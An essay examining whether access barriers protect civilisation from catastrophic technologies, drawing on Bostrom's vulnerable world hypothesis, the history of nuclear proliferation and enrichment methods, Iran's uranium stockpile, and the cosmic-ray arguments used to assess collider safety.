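# Does the difficulty of making catastrophic technologies protect civilisation?

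## What does it mean to say that difficulty protects civilisation?

Several technologies can kill millions of people, but none has yet destroyed civilisation. Part of the reason may be that the worst ones are hard to get. A nuclear weapon requires rare material, industrial plant and specialists, and few of the people who might want to destroy a country could assemble these. Writers on catastrophic risk disagree about how reassuring this is. Some see a safety margin, a gap between what people willing to destroy civilisation can do and what destroying it would require. Others attribute civilisation's survival so far to luck, or think the margin is shrinking. The access barrier to a given catastrophe is everything a person or group must have before they can cause it (knowledge, skill, material, money, an organisation). The dispute is about how high these barriers are, what maintains them and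 how long they will last.

### Easy nukes

The best-known introduction to the subject is a thought experiment in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, starts with the discovery of the nuclear chain reaction. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of it on a walk on 12 September 1933, after reading in the newspaper that the nuclear physicist Lord Rutherford had dismissed the idea of drawing useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Physicists later found that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. Bostrom asks us to suppose instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current from a battery through a metal object between two sheets of glass.

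In this other history, Szilard first tries to keep the discovery secret. Few of his colleagues will stop publishing unless he tells them why, and telling them spreads the secret. Meanwhile physics advances, and before long any inventive science student could make the same discovery. So Szilard goes to Einstein, as he did in reality, and they warn President Roosevelt. Roosevelt might ban nuclear physics outside secure laboratories. But he could not explain the ban in public, and some of the physicists it put out of work would guess the reason. Scientists in other countries would make the discovery anyway.

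The remaining option is to control the materials. A government could outlaw glass and seize batteries, but it couldn't abolish metal, broken glass lies everywhere, and people hide things. Bostrom supposes that by this stage extortionists, nihilists and people who were just curious have destroyed many cities, and the state enforces its bans with informants, constant surveillance and on-the-spot executions. He calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until society has collapsed so far that nobody can assemble a bomb from what is left. Even then, the survivors would pass down the knowledge of how to make one, and their descendants would be in danger again once they could make sheet glass and generators. Bostrom concludes that we were lucky nuclear weapons turned out to be hard to make.

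Bostrom's story is useful because it changes a single fact of physics and keeps the people, governments and motives the same. He partly credits treaties and anti-proliferation work for the small number of nuclear states in the real world, but in his story no treaty would have been enough. The story is not evidence that the shortcut it describes exists.

### Vulnerable and friendly worlds

Bostrom generalises by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones, which turned out to include nuclear weapons, are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has drawn many balls so far, none of them black, and cannot put any back.

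The vulnerable world hypothesis, put loosely, is that the urn holds at least one black ball. Bostrom's precise version is a conditional. If technological development goes on, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless by then it has sufficiently left what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines that condition by three features:

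1. States have limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot reliably stop an individual or small group from breaking the law, even where more than 99 per cent of the population strongly objects to the act.
2. The world has limited capacity for global governance. No dependable mechanism solves coordination problems between states when vital security interests are at stake.
3. Motives are diverse. Many actors pursue their own interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

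Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to that residual and that no threat of punishment would deter them. In a world of eight billion, that is more than eight thousand people. The figure is a guess, not based on surveys or crime statistics, but the easy-nukes story requires only a few hundred of them, since each could destroy a city without coordinating with the others.

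The more damage one successful attempt can do, the harder a technology must be to make for civilisation to be safe. Bostrom imagines a world where a semi-skilled team of five needs a year to build a single bulky bomb of a few kilotons. Most cities would probably escape, and he doubts that this world would count as vulnerable. If the same team could instead use the year to produce a pathogen that can kill billions from one release, he expects civilisation to fall within a few years.

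Difficulty can protect civilisation from deliberate destruction by individuals and small groups, but not from every danger Bostrom describes. He also considers nuclear powers with a strong incentive to strike first, billions of people who each do slight damage that adds up (as with greenhouse gases), and a physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet. Difficulty may help by limiting the number of nuclear powers. Otherwise it does little in these cases, because the people involved already have the means and most of them don't intend a catastrophe.

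"Devastation" here means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts for over a decade. Both are far outside modern experience. Bostrom notes that the two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of the population. He also notes that world GDP fell by an estimated 15 per cent or less in the Great Depression and mostly recovered within a few years.

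A disaster that killed 15 per cent of humanity would be terrible, but it would fall well short of an existential catastrophe, which is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. Bostrom's earlier paper, *Existential Risks*, used a similar definition, covering outcomes that annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he deliberately set a lower threshold because he thought people would accept drastic measures to prevent disasters much less severe than extinction, and he treated the existential version as a separate hypothesis. The two kinds of disaster also differ in the evidence they would leave, since billions of people would survive to record one that killed 15 per cent of humanity.

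The scientist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calls the rival view the "friendly world hypothesis": humanity is extremely unlikely ever to gain capabilities that make its civilisation's extinction near-inevitable, even if policing and global governance stay as weak as they are. He offers this as a very rough converse of Bostrom's claim, rather than its strict negation, because he wanted a position that somebody might actually hold, with a continuum of views in between. As worded, both hypotheses could be true, because Nielsen writes about the extinction of civilisation rather than the devastation Bostrom describes. A world in which small groups could kill a fifth of humanity, but never all of it, would satisfy both. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, changes the threshold again by restating the vulnerable world as one that contains a "recipe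 for ruin", a cheap and easily made technology that could end humanity or kill perhaps more than 90 per cent of it. The definitions differ enough that people who argue about whether the world is "vulnerable" can easily have different disasters in mind.

Bostrom calls it an open question whether his hypothesis is true, and says only that on present evidence it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Nielsen says he implicitly believed in a friendly world for most of his life, and complains that many technology enthusiasts accept the idea as obvious and never argue for it.

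### The argument in premises

An argument is available, though, and it goes like this:

1. The most destructive capabilities have high access barriers.
2. The people who can get past those barriers are few, and they seldom want to destroy civilisation.
3. Both of these things will stay true.

If all three hold, civilisation has a safety margin and can expect to keep it.

*The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), by Dario Amodei, states the first two premises clearly, though Amodei doubts the third. He reasons that mass destruction takes both motive and ability, and that the two may be negatively correlated. A disturbed loner can carry out a school shooting but probably cannot release a plague. Someone who could release one is likely to have a doctorate in molecular biology, a disciplined character, a promising career and much to lose. If that is right, fewer people are both able and willing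 than if the two traits were independent. Amodei acknowledges exceptions, naming the mathematician Theodore Kaczynski, who evaded the FBI for nearly twenty years, and the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995.

Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, challenges the third premise by quoting the technologist Bill Joy. About 25 years earlier, Joy wrote that nuclear weapons had required "effectively unavailable" raw materials and protected information, whereas genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would need neither rare materials nor large facilities. Amodei fears that AI will now supply the missing skill as well, giving a loner the abilities of a virologist. One can therefore accept that the margin has existed and still expect it to disappear.

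The second premise also has a gap. Nielsen worries that a great many people want power over others, and that competition for power could push them towards dangerous capabilities even if they have no wish to cause ruin. This is his reply to an imagined sceptic, who argues that most people do not want to blow up the world, so it should be enough to watch the few who do. Nielsen thinks this argument is fair but incomplete.

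### The argument from the record

People often mix the premises with a second argument, that nothing has destroyed civilisation yet, so the margin must be real. This argument doesn't depend on any account of barriers. The economist Bryan Caplan made it bluntly in Econlib's *What Me Worry* (2006). He argued that unless fears of disaster almost always came to nothing, humanity would already be extinct or back in the Stone Age, because nobody gets lucky "a million times in a row". He answered the objection that modern conditions are different by saying that conditions have changed radically many times, from hunting to farming to industry to information, and that a pessimist could have said at each step that the past was no longer a guide. In a 2016 Econlib piece, he counted nuclear physics among the forces that have so far benefited humanity and advised anyone estimating the chance of disaster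 to start with the base rate.

Caplan's figure of a million is far too large for this question. A reader commenting on the later Econlib post pointed out that nobody had the means to wreck the planet until perhaps ten generations ago, so luck played no part in the first 999,995 of those million occasions. That leaves only a few trials, and some of them came close to catastrophe. Eliezer Yudkowsky's reply to Caplan, *So Far*, grants that technology has been good for humanity for a long time, but asks how things would have gone if Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer in the Cuban missile crisis, had had a hotter temper.

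The survivorship objection is more fundamental. Only survivors can read the record, so they will find no civilisation-ending disaster in it whether the danger was slight or severe. The absence of such a disaster may therefore be weak evidence of a wide margin of safety.

### What holds the barriers up

The third premise depends on why the barriers have held, which the record does not show. Some barriers are physical and need no upkeep. Glass, metal and a battery cannot produce a nuclear explosion, whatever governments do and however cheap laboratories become.

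It is hard to recognise one. Nielsen imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands of magnesium grains under a thin inert coating. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire and would find the idea implausible. But with a little oxygen and an intense spark, one of them could start a fire that spread across the sands, taking its oxygen from the carbon dioxide. Nielsen has made only basic checks on the chemistry, but his point would hold even if a good deal of it were wrong. Until they understood the reaction, the inhabitants could not have told whether a law of nature ruled out fire or they just didn't know how to make one.

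The Earth's long history may be evidence that no catastrophe is really easy to cause, since one that was would have happened by accident and left nobody to discuss it. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, finds this argument reasonable up to a point. However, chance explores only a minute fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, while someone who understands the physics can go straight to the dangerous ones. Nielsen also notes that danger depends on circumstances as well as physical law. A pathogen may be deadly to one population and harmless to another with immunity, and it matters whether a missile shield arrives before or after the missiles.

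The need for skill and resources is another real barrier, but ordinary progress lowers it, because much of engineering is making difficult things cheaper and simpler. Bostrom gives the example of laser isotope separation, a way of enriching uranium. He would discourage research on it because any method that produces weapons-grade material with less energy or a smaller plant removes part of this barrier.

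The rest of the protection comes from law and policing, including secrecy, controls on materials, inspections and the threat of prison. These measures last only as long as people keep enforcing them, and Bostrom doubts that they would be enough against a black ball. Censorship can only delay the spread of a technology, since others can rediscover what one government hides. Punishment does not deter the apocalyptic residual. Controls on materials can work very well, but only where the material is already scarce. They protect the real world from plutonium bombs because plutonium is scarce, but they could not have protected Szilard's imaginary world, where a bomb could be made with glass.

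A single technology can have barriers of all these kinds at once. Nuclear weapons are rare because fissile material is hard to obtain, not because energy is expensive. Nielsen calculates that the electricity to match a one-kilotonne explosion would cost on the order of $50,000. The laws of physics make fissile material necessary for a bomb, the state of engineering determines how hard it is to make, and governments decide how closely to guard it.

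## Why have nuclear weapons stayed hard to make?

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. That is fewer than many people once feared. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. As far as anyone knows, no group outside government has ever built a nuclear weapon.

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of difficulty holding back a technology that could threaten civilisation. But making a bomb takes knowledge, material, money and an organisation, and governments have worked against the spread of these weapons for most of the time they have existed. We can't tell which barrier mattered just from the small number of states that have them.

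### Knowledge

For a while, ignorance was a barrier. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, chief of staff of the US armed forces at the end of the Second World War, said of the atomic bomb, "The bomb will never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives." Leahy did know explosives, and had taught physics and chemistry at the naval academy, but the bomb depended on new physics that his experience didn't cover. After Hiroshima, everyone knew that a bomb could work, and the remaining secret was how to design one.

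In the 1960s the Livermore laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons for the US government, tested how much that secret mattered. It called the project the Nth Country Experiment. Strategists had worried about the "4th country problem", meaning who would get the bomb after the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, and they began to speak of the Nth country after France tested one in 1960. Much of what the public knows about the experiment comes from declassified papers published by the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute in Washington.

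In the spring of 1964 the laboratory asked two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Pipkorn and David Dobson, for a credible weapon design. The explosion had to be "militarily significant", meaning that a few such bombs would give a small country more influence abroad. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could read anything in the open literature and use unclassified computing and technical help, but they could not use classified information. They could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, because the managers worried that a raised eyebrow might give something away.

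Livermore expected the work to take a year. It took three years part-time, or about three person-years. In April 1967 the laboratory gave the design a "hypothetical test", relying on its own experts' judgement without building or exploding anything. Dobson and Selden learned the result only after their last briefing at Livermore, when James Frank, a veteran weapons designer there, told them that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. They said they could have finished much sooner with a simpler design, but found the harder problem more appealing. Two reviewers at the time pointed out that a real government might care more about quick results.

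Someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done this, and Frank thought not. The laboratory was selective, and these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They also had Livermore's computers for their calculations, and they only had to produce a design. Frank doubted that even a stolen set of blueprints would give another country the bomb, because understanding is much harder to pass on than documents. The National Security Archive connects his remark with tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn from practice and colleagues but not from written instructions. Because the project ended with a design on paper, it could hardly test for this skill. The physicists also admitted that they saw no way to design a credible thermonuclear weapon, the far more powerful kind, without test explosions.

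Three newcomers produced a workable design for a first-generation bomb before the internet existed, without using any secret documents. The US government still guards design information, and when the Department of Energy released the experiment's papers, it blacked out even the list of books and articles the three had read. The Archive's historians find it hard to fault that caution, but they consider access to fissile material the most significant barrier to proliferation, and the experiment's budget is evidence for their view.

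### Material

In the Livermore papers, C. R. Henry estimated what the imaginary country would have to spend and concluded that plutonium production would be the major expense. A reactor and the plants to process its fuel would cost about $60 million in the money of the time, plus about $10 million a year for uranium and the wages of several hundred people. Designing the weapon had taken three person-years. In *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (2008), Wood, Glaser and Kemp likewise call the production of fissile material the most difficult step in building a nuclear weapon.

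A country can get the fissile material for a bomb in two main ways, by making plutonium or by enriching uranium. Plutonium hardly exists in nature, so a country has to make it in a reactor and then extract it chemically from intensely radioactive fuel. Uranium is common, but only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope (a variant of an element with its own atomic mass) that a reactor or a bomb needs. The rest is almost entirely uranium-238. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent uranium-235, while weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90 per cent.

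Chemists usually separate substances by making them react differently, but two isotopes of one element react almost identically. The two main uranium isotopes differ in mass by a little over 1 per cent. A process that relies on so small a difference changes the mixture only slightly at each stage, so the plant must feed the product of each stage into the next. In gaseous diffusion, the method used in the huge American plants of the 1940s and 1950s, pumps push a uranium gas through porous barriers, and the lighter molecules get through slightly faster. Even a perfect pass improves the ratio of the isotopes by less than half a per cent, so the plant needs a very long chain of stages, with pumping at every one.

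This barrier exists partly because natural uranium now contains less uranium-235 than it once did. Uranium-235 decays faster than uranium-238, and about two billion years ago it made up roughly 3 per cent of natural uranium, about the level in modern reactor fuel. Anders Sandberg notes in *Differential Technology Development* that a chain reaction started by itself at that time in a body of uranium ore in Gabon. Like Bostrom, Sandberg attributes the difficulty to luck, and he adds that the costly plants for refining the material have no other use.

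### Energy

Energy is cheap, unlike fissile material. Nielsen gets his figure of about $50,000 per kilotonne by pricing the explosion's energy as electricity. A kilotonne of yield is a little over 4 trillion joules. A kilowatt-hour is almost 4 million joules and costs perhaps 5 cents wholesale.

Real weapons have been cheaper than that. Nielsen gives the example of the American B83, a thermonuclear bomb with a yield of up to 1.2 megatonnes, which a Brookings Institution study priced at $4.9 million in 1996 dollars. The price includes research, development and testing, but not operations or other costs after deployment. It comes to about $8,000 per kilotonne in 2023 dollars, less than a sixth of what the same energy would cost as electricity. This is possible because the energy is already in the nuclei, and the builder pays only to release it.

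The Manhattan Project, by contrast, cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars, roughly two thousand times as much as one B83. The government spent that money on research, factories and several parallel attempts, before anyone had a bomb. The B83's price is what another bomb costs a state that already has the factories. Nearly all of the difficulty lies in getting started, so it limits how many countries own nuclear weapons much more than how many weapons each of them can build.

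Early plants used enormous amounts of energy to separate uranium isotopes. The thermodynamic minimum is very small, far less than any plant has ever used. The separation methods wasted the rest, which left room for more efficient ones.

### From diffusion to centrifuges

The better method was the gas centrifuge, a rotor that spins uranium gas in a vacuum casing so fast that the heavier molecules collect nearer the wall. It owes much to Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who worked on centrifuges in the Soviet Union. After his release in 1956, US intelligence agents intercepted him, and the Americans eventually persuaded him to repeat the work at the University of Virginia. According to Wood and colleagues, his machines led to the advanced centrifuges of the United States and western Europe, and centrifuges became the main method of enriching uranium worldwide. The technology spread from the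 Netherlands to Pakistan, and from there to Libya, Iran and North Korea.

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT who had advised the US State Department, argued in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that nearly all states could build a basic centrifuge of 1960s design without foreign help and without materials that export controls could stop. In a passage quoted by Milan (2025) in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, Kemp compares such centrifuges with the wartime diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which employed some 12,000 people at its peak, covered 44 acres and by 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could have built a centrifuge plant that enriched enough uranium for one bomb a year, fitted into a school cafeteria and ran on one diesel generator. Kemp thought that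 in 2014 such a plant might cost as little as $20 million.

That price is for the enrichment plant alone, and it assumes that the builders succeed. Kemp bases his view that they can on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries. He interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen of them, including Pakistan and Iran, and drew on once-secret American and British government studies. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he said the technical barrier disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s, when ordinary manufacturing overtook what had been state of the art in the 1950s. He thought the remaining difficulty was running a research programme at all. Domestic politics and bureaucracy seem to have held back Libya, and possibly Iraq.

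Kemp's history covers only states that decided to try, and a government that expects to fail is less likely to start, so "nearly all states" goes somewhat beyond the twenty cases. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, praised the paper but doubted that one article would settle a question that had divided American specialists since 1945. Even a more cautious version of Kemp's claim suggests that nuclear weapons have become easier to make since the Manhattan Project.

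South Africa shows that a determined government could build nuclear weapons without centrifuges. It developed its own enrichment process and had built six bombs by the end of the 1980s, with a programme that was tiny by American or Soviet standards. It dismantled the bombs before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991.

### Lasers

The next step may be laser enrichment. A laser tuned to a precise wavelength can excite one isotope and leave the other almost unaffected, which makes the two easier to separate. The plant no longer relies on the tiny difference in mass between the isotopes, so it could need far fewer stages. Bostrom wanted scientists to leave this line of research alone.

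For decades, it seemed that laser enrichment of uranium might be too difficult to develop. James Acton recounts in *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* (2016) that an American enrichment company abandoned the country's own laser programme in 1999, after 27 years and more than $2 billion. In 2003 the same company gave up on SILEX, an Australian laser process, because it was too expensive to commercialise. General Electric's purchase of the rights to SILEX in 2006 attracted little attention.

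Those who dismissed laser enrichment did so too soon. Global Laser Enrichment, the company now developing the process, announced a successful large-scale demonstration in September 2025. On 30 November 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed it to build a plant in Paducah, Kentucky, which could be the world's first commercial laser enrichment plant, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC issues licence for world's first commercial laser enrichment plant* (2026). The plant would mostly reprocess depleted uranium left over from the old diffusion plant next door, and the licence caps enrichment at 8 per cent. The company has not yet made a final investment decision. It hopes to begin production by the end of 2030, as Fakti.bg's *US approves first laser uranium enrichment plant* reports. Until then, centrifuges will continue to do the world's commercial enrichment.

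WKMS's *Global Laser Enrichment granted license for first-of-its-kind uranium facility in Paducah* (2026) puts the cost of the plant at $1.76 billion. An amateur could not copy it, but specialists worry that a state could hide a smaller version. NTI's *The Double-Edged Sword of Laser Enrichment* explains that such a plant could be compact and use little electricity, so satellites would be less likely to spot it. Fewer stages could also shorten the time between deciding to build a bomb and having the material. And because hospitals, factories and universities all buy specialised lasers, an order for them reveals little about the buyer's purpose. These are predictions about plants that don't exist yet. If they are right, lasers would make inspection and intelligence less effective but do less to reduce the need for skill, since the people who made SILEX work had decades of practice and a great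 deal of money.

### Iran in late 2026

Iran shows how far a state can get past the material barrier without building a bomb. By the IAEA's last count, it had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent. That is most of the way to weapons grade, since natural uranium contains about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235, and uranium enriched to 60 per cent contains less than one. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, said the stock could be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran decided to make them, but that this did not mean Iran had one, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. Iran has long said its programme is peaceful.

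Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and went to war with Iran again in late February 2026. The 2025 bombing destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants known at the time. But in a report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA still could not verify the location or condition of Iran's uranium stock, or rule out that Iran had diverted some of it, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Inspectors also don't know the exact location of another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the bombing began, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that the agency's board referred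 Iran to the UN Security Council in September 2026, the first such referral in 20 years.

An enrichment plant is a large, fixed target, but several years of its output weigh less than a small car, and uranium-235 keeps for hundreds of millions of years. The difficulty of making the material protects others while a country is still producing it. After that, they have to rely on knowing where it is.

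### Why only nine?

Most states that overcame the technical difficulty of making a bomb still don't have one, which suggests that difficulty isn't the main reason most states have none. More than a dozen countries developed centrifuges independently, and many of them, including Italy and Sweden, never made weapons. Kemp thinks that most capable states are content to know they could build a bomb if they needed to. They have good economic and security ties with countries that oppose proliferation, and would lose more by breaking those ties than they would gain from a weapon. He also gives some credit to the norm against nuclear weapons, which nearly all nations have endorsed by signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He worries most about states that have few economic and security ties of this kind or that face a threat to their existence, and names North Korea and Iran.

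Kemp found that existing export controls would not have prevented past centrifuge programmes. But he allows that obstacles to buying technology hinder a badly run programme, which probably helps in a case like Libya's. Acton judges the wider system more favourably, calling the management of civilian nuclear technology with military uses "remarkably successful to date", though he sees growing stress on it and bleak prospects for strengthening it. Sandberg, whose view falls between theirs, thinks the engineering was demanding enough to make controls on materials and components feasible, but that political pressure has done more than legal restrictions to sustain the system.

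I think technical difficulty also makes the political restraints on nuclear weapons work better. A programme that takes ten years and needs a large building gives other governments time to notice it, and then to threaten or bargain. It also gives the country's own leaders time to change their minds. This fits Sandberg's survey of technology bans, which found that bans can work when the equipment is large, expensive and visible, or when few people want the technology, and tend to fail when the equipment is cheap and easy to hide. Diffusion plants were among the most visible industrial sites. Centrifuge plants are much less visible, and laser plants may be less visible still. As enrichment gets easier to hide, the number of nuclear states will depend more on how many governments want the bomb.

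### Who the barrier keeps out

Lack of desire is a poor explanation for why no terrorist group has a nuclear bomb. Deterrence and trade agreements mean little to a group that wants mass death, and it takes only one such group. Difficulty seems to be the main reason. Kemp's claim about a cafeteria-sized plant concerns states, so it doesn't show that a rich cult could build one. A government can give its engineers land, years of salary and a legal excuse for what they buy, and can keep the police away. Libya's government did all of this and its programme still failed. A private group would have to work in secret without that support, and would also need the uranium and the skill to turn the plant's product into a weapon.

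A group that cannot enrich uranium could try to steal or buy enriched material instead. The barriers would then be guards, inspectors and accurate records, so a missing stockpile is a worry even if its owner never builds a bomb. Selden, who later became chief scientist of the US Air Force, thought a terrorist bomb was "certainly possible" for a group with real technical ability and a lot of resources. Few groups have had both. The absence of a terrorist bomb so far is only modest evidence of how far such groups are from building one, because nobody knows how many have seriously tried.

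One bomb, or even several, would also fall far short of Bostrom's threshold for devastation, which today means about 1.2 billion deaths. Making a bomb is much harder in reality than in his imagined world where a team of five could do it, and he doubted that even that world was vulnerable. So there is a real safety margin against small groups, which would struggle to get a first weapon and would need an arsenal to reach the threshold.

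The nuclear states overcame this barrier long ago, some of them before 1950. The largest can now add another megatonne of explosive yield for less than many buildings cost, and a war between them could kill on the scale Bostrom had in mind. The near misses of the Cold War all happened between governments that could already make the bomb.

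## Is there a physical reason why the most destructive technologies should be the hardest?

Bostrom and Sandberg both attribute the difficulty of making nuclear weapons to luck. If they are right, the next dangerous technology could be easy to make. But nuclear weapons might instead be an example of a general rule that the most destructive technologies are hard to make for physical reasons.

Energy is the most obvious physical reason, but it limits only some technologies. With dynamite, greater destruction generally takes more energy, which the user has to supply, so flattening a city is harder than flattening a house. A self-sustaining process draws most of what it needs from its surroundings. A dropped match can burn down a dry forest because the trees supply almost all the energy, and a released virus uses its hosts' cells to copy itself. Most of the technologies that worry people in this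 debate are self-sustaining in this way, so energy requirements do little to limit them.

A better argument for a rule starts from how many chances these processes have already had.

### What nature has already tried

If a runaway process were easy to start, nature would probably have started it by now. Nielsen, who first heard this argument as a graduate student, illustrates it with ice-nine, a fictional form of ice from Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*. Ice-nine stays solid at room temperature and makes any liquid water it touches freeze into the same form, so one crystal dropped into the sea would solidify the oceans. Water has had billions of years to form such a crystal by chance, and the seas are still liquid, so ice-nine is probably impossible, or at least very hard to form.

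Suppose a process has a probability p of starting in any one trial, and it has not started in N independent natural trials. The probability of its never starting in those trials is (1 − p)^N, which is about e^(−pN) when p is small. If p were greater than 3/N, that probability would be less than about 5 per cent, so p is probably below 3/N. If so, n more trials of the same kind carry a risk of at most about 3n/N. With a billion natural trials and a thousand human ones, that is three in a million.

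This only works if the human trials resemble the natural ones. It also assumes that somebody would be alive to notice a failure, which is doubtful if the failure destroys the Earth. Physicists faced both problems when they built machines that some people feared would destroy it.

### Cosmic rays and colliders

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory, smashes the nuclei of heavy atoms into one another. Before the collider opened, the laboratory's director asked a committee of physicists to collect the safety arguments in a report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, list the fears the report covered. A collision might make a black hole that swallowed the Earth. It might tip empty space into a state of lower energy, a change that would spread at the speed of light.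 Or it might produce a stable "strangelet", a lump of exotic nuclear matter that turns the ordinary matter it meets into more of the same.

The usual reply is the cosmic-ray argument, which *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) traces to a 1983 paper by Piet Hut and Martin Rees on the stability of the vacuum. Cosmic rays are particles that arrive from space at enormous speed and constantly collide with matter, on Earth and everywhere else.

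The Moon has no atmosphere to shield it from cosmic rays, some of which are heavy nuclei, and its surface contains heavy elements. According to *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), written for the larger collider near Geneva, heavy nuclei have therefore been colliding on the Moon for billions of years, at energies comparable to or higher than those in man-made experiments. The Moon has survived, which is better evidence that such collisions are safe than the Earth's survival is, because people might have lived to see the Moon destroyed but could not have outlived the Earth.

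But when a cosmic ray hits the Moon, it strikes a nucleus that is standing still, and the debris carries on in the same direction. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, calculated that strangelets made this way could leave at within about 0.005 per cent of the speed of light, perhaps too fast to react with anything. In RHIC two beams meet head-on with equal energy, so the debris can be nearly at rest. The three physicists feared that this difference might offset the far greater number of collisions in nature. Reasoning from the Moon's survival gave them a chance of "only" on the order of one in a thousand that five years of RHIC would destroy the Earth.

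So they looked for a natural equivalent of a collider and found one in interstellar space, where cosmic rays sometimes hit each other and some of the collisions leave slow debris. Any strangelets in that debris would eventually end up inside stars and destroy them, which astronomers would notice. This argument gave a much lower figure for the risk. The Geneva review points out that it has its own assumption, that strangelets do not decay much faster than stars form.

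The physicist Adrian Kent thought both sets of authors were too easily reassured. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, he pointed out that their bounds depended on assumptions about how strangelets form, how fast they move, how they interact with nuclei and how long they last. He also objected to treating a bound of about one in 10,000 as a comfortable margin when the loss would be the whole Earth. With today's population of about eight billion, a one in 10,000 chance of killing everyone means an expected loss of 800,000 lives.

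Ord and his colleagues made the more general criticism that when an argument gives a very small probability of disaster, the chance that the argument is wrong may matter more than the figure it produces. Suppose a safety argument puts the risk at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that it contains a serious mistake. If the true risk in that case is one in a thousand, the overall risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the argument's estimate. This criticism applies to every argument from nature's record, including the one about ice-nine.

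The collider argument still holds up fairly well. In the Geneva review, physicists used a model as well as the record. In the model, heavy-ion collisions act like a hot furnace, where large, fragile lumps of matter are unlikely to form, and the first thousand such collisions at the new machine would give a first test of it. Tegmark and Bostrom cite the Brookhaven report's conclusion that nature would trigger any such disaster at least a thousand times as often as colliders would. Vacuum decay is an awkward case because nobody could watch it happen elsewhere and survive, but they bounded that risk too, using how late in the universe's history the Earth formed.

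### A reactor that nobody built

Nuclear chain reactions occurred naturally in the ancient reactor in Gabon's uranium ore. Groundwater seeping through the ore slowed the neutrons, which helped them split more uranium. As the rock heated up, the water boiled away and the reaction died down until water returned. This cycle repeated for a very long time and left behind little more than some partly used uranium.

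A chain reaction once started naturally in uranium ore in Gabon without causing an explosion. Ore with 3 per cent uranium-235 cannot explode like a bomb, however much of it there is. A bomb needs far more highly enriched uranium, or plutonium, and the pieces must come together in a fraction of a second. No geological process meets either requirement, but a weapons designer can meet both. Someone who had known about Gabon in 1930 might therefore have wrongly taken it as reassuring evidence that an atomic bomb was impossible.

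### Random search and directed search

Nielsen's main reply to the argument from ice-nine is that chance searches at random, whereas someone who understands water could use theory to decide where to look. The number of ways to arrange a collection of water molecules grows exponentially with the number of molecules, so billions of years of random jostling have tried only a tiny fraction of them. Nielsen argues that dangerous new weapons usually come from better understanding, so the fact that chance never produced one is weak evidence that nobody can. He does not suggest that ice-nine itself is likely to exist.

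Proteins illustrate the scale. A small protein is a chain of about 100 amino acids, each one of 20 kinds, so there are 20^100 possible chains, or about 10^130. The Earth has very roughly 10^30 microbes, and about 10^17 seconds have passed since life began. If that many microbes had each tried a new chain every second since then, they would have tried about 10^47 chains, or one in every 10^83 of those possible.

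Evolution does better than a purely random search because it keeps what works and builds on it, which is how it found eyes and wings in such a vast space of possible designs. But each step must leave an organism that can survive and reproduce, whereas a human designer can skip the steps in between. Evolution also has no tendency to seek out the most destructive designs.

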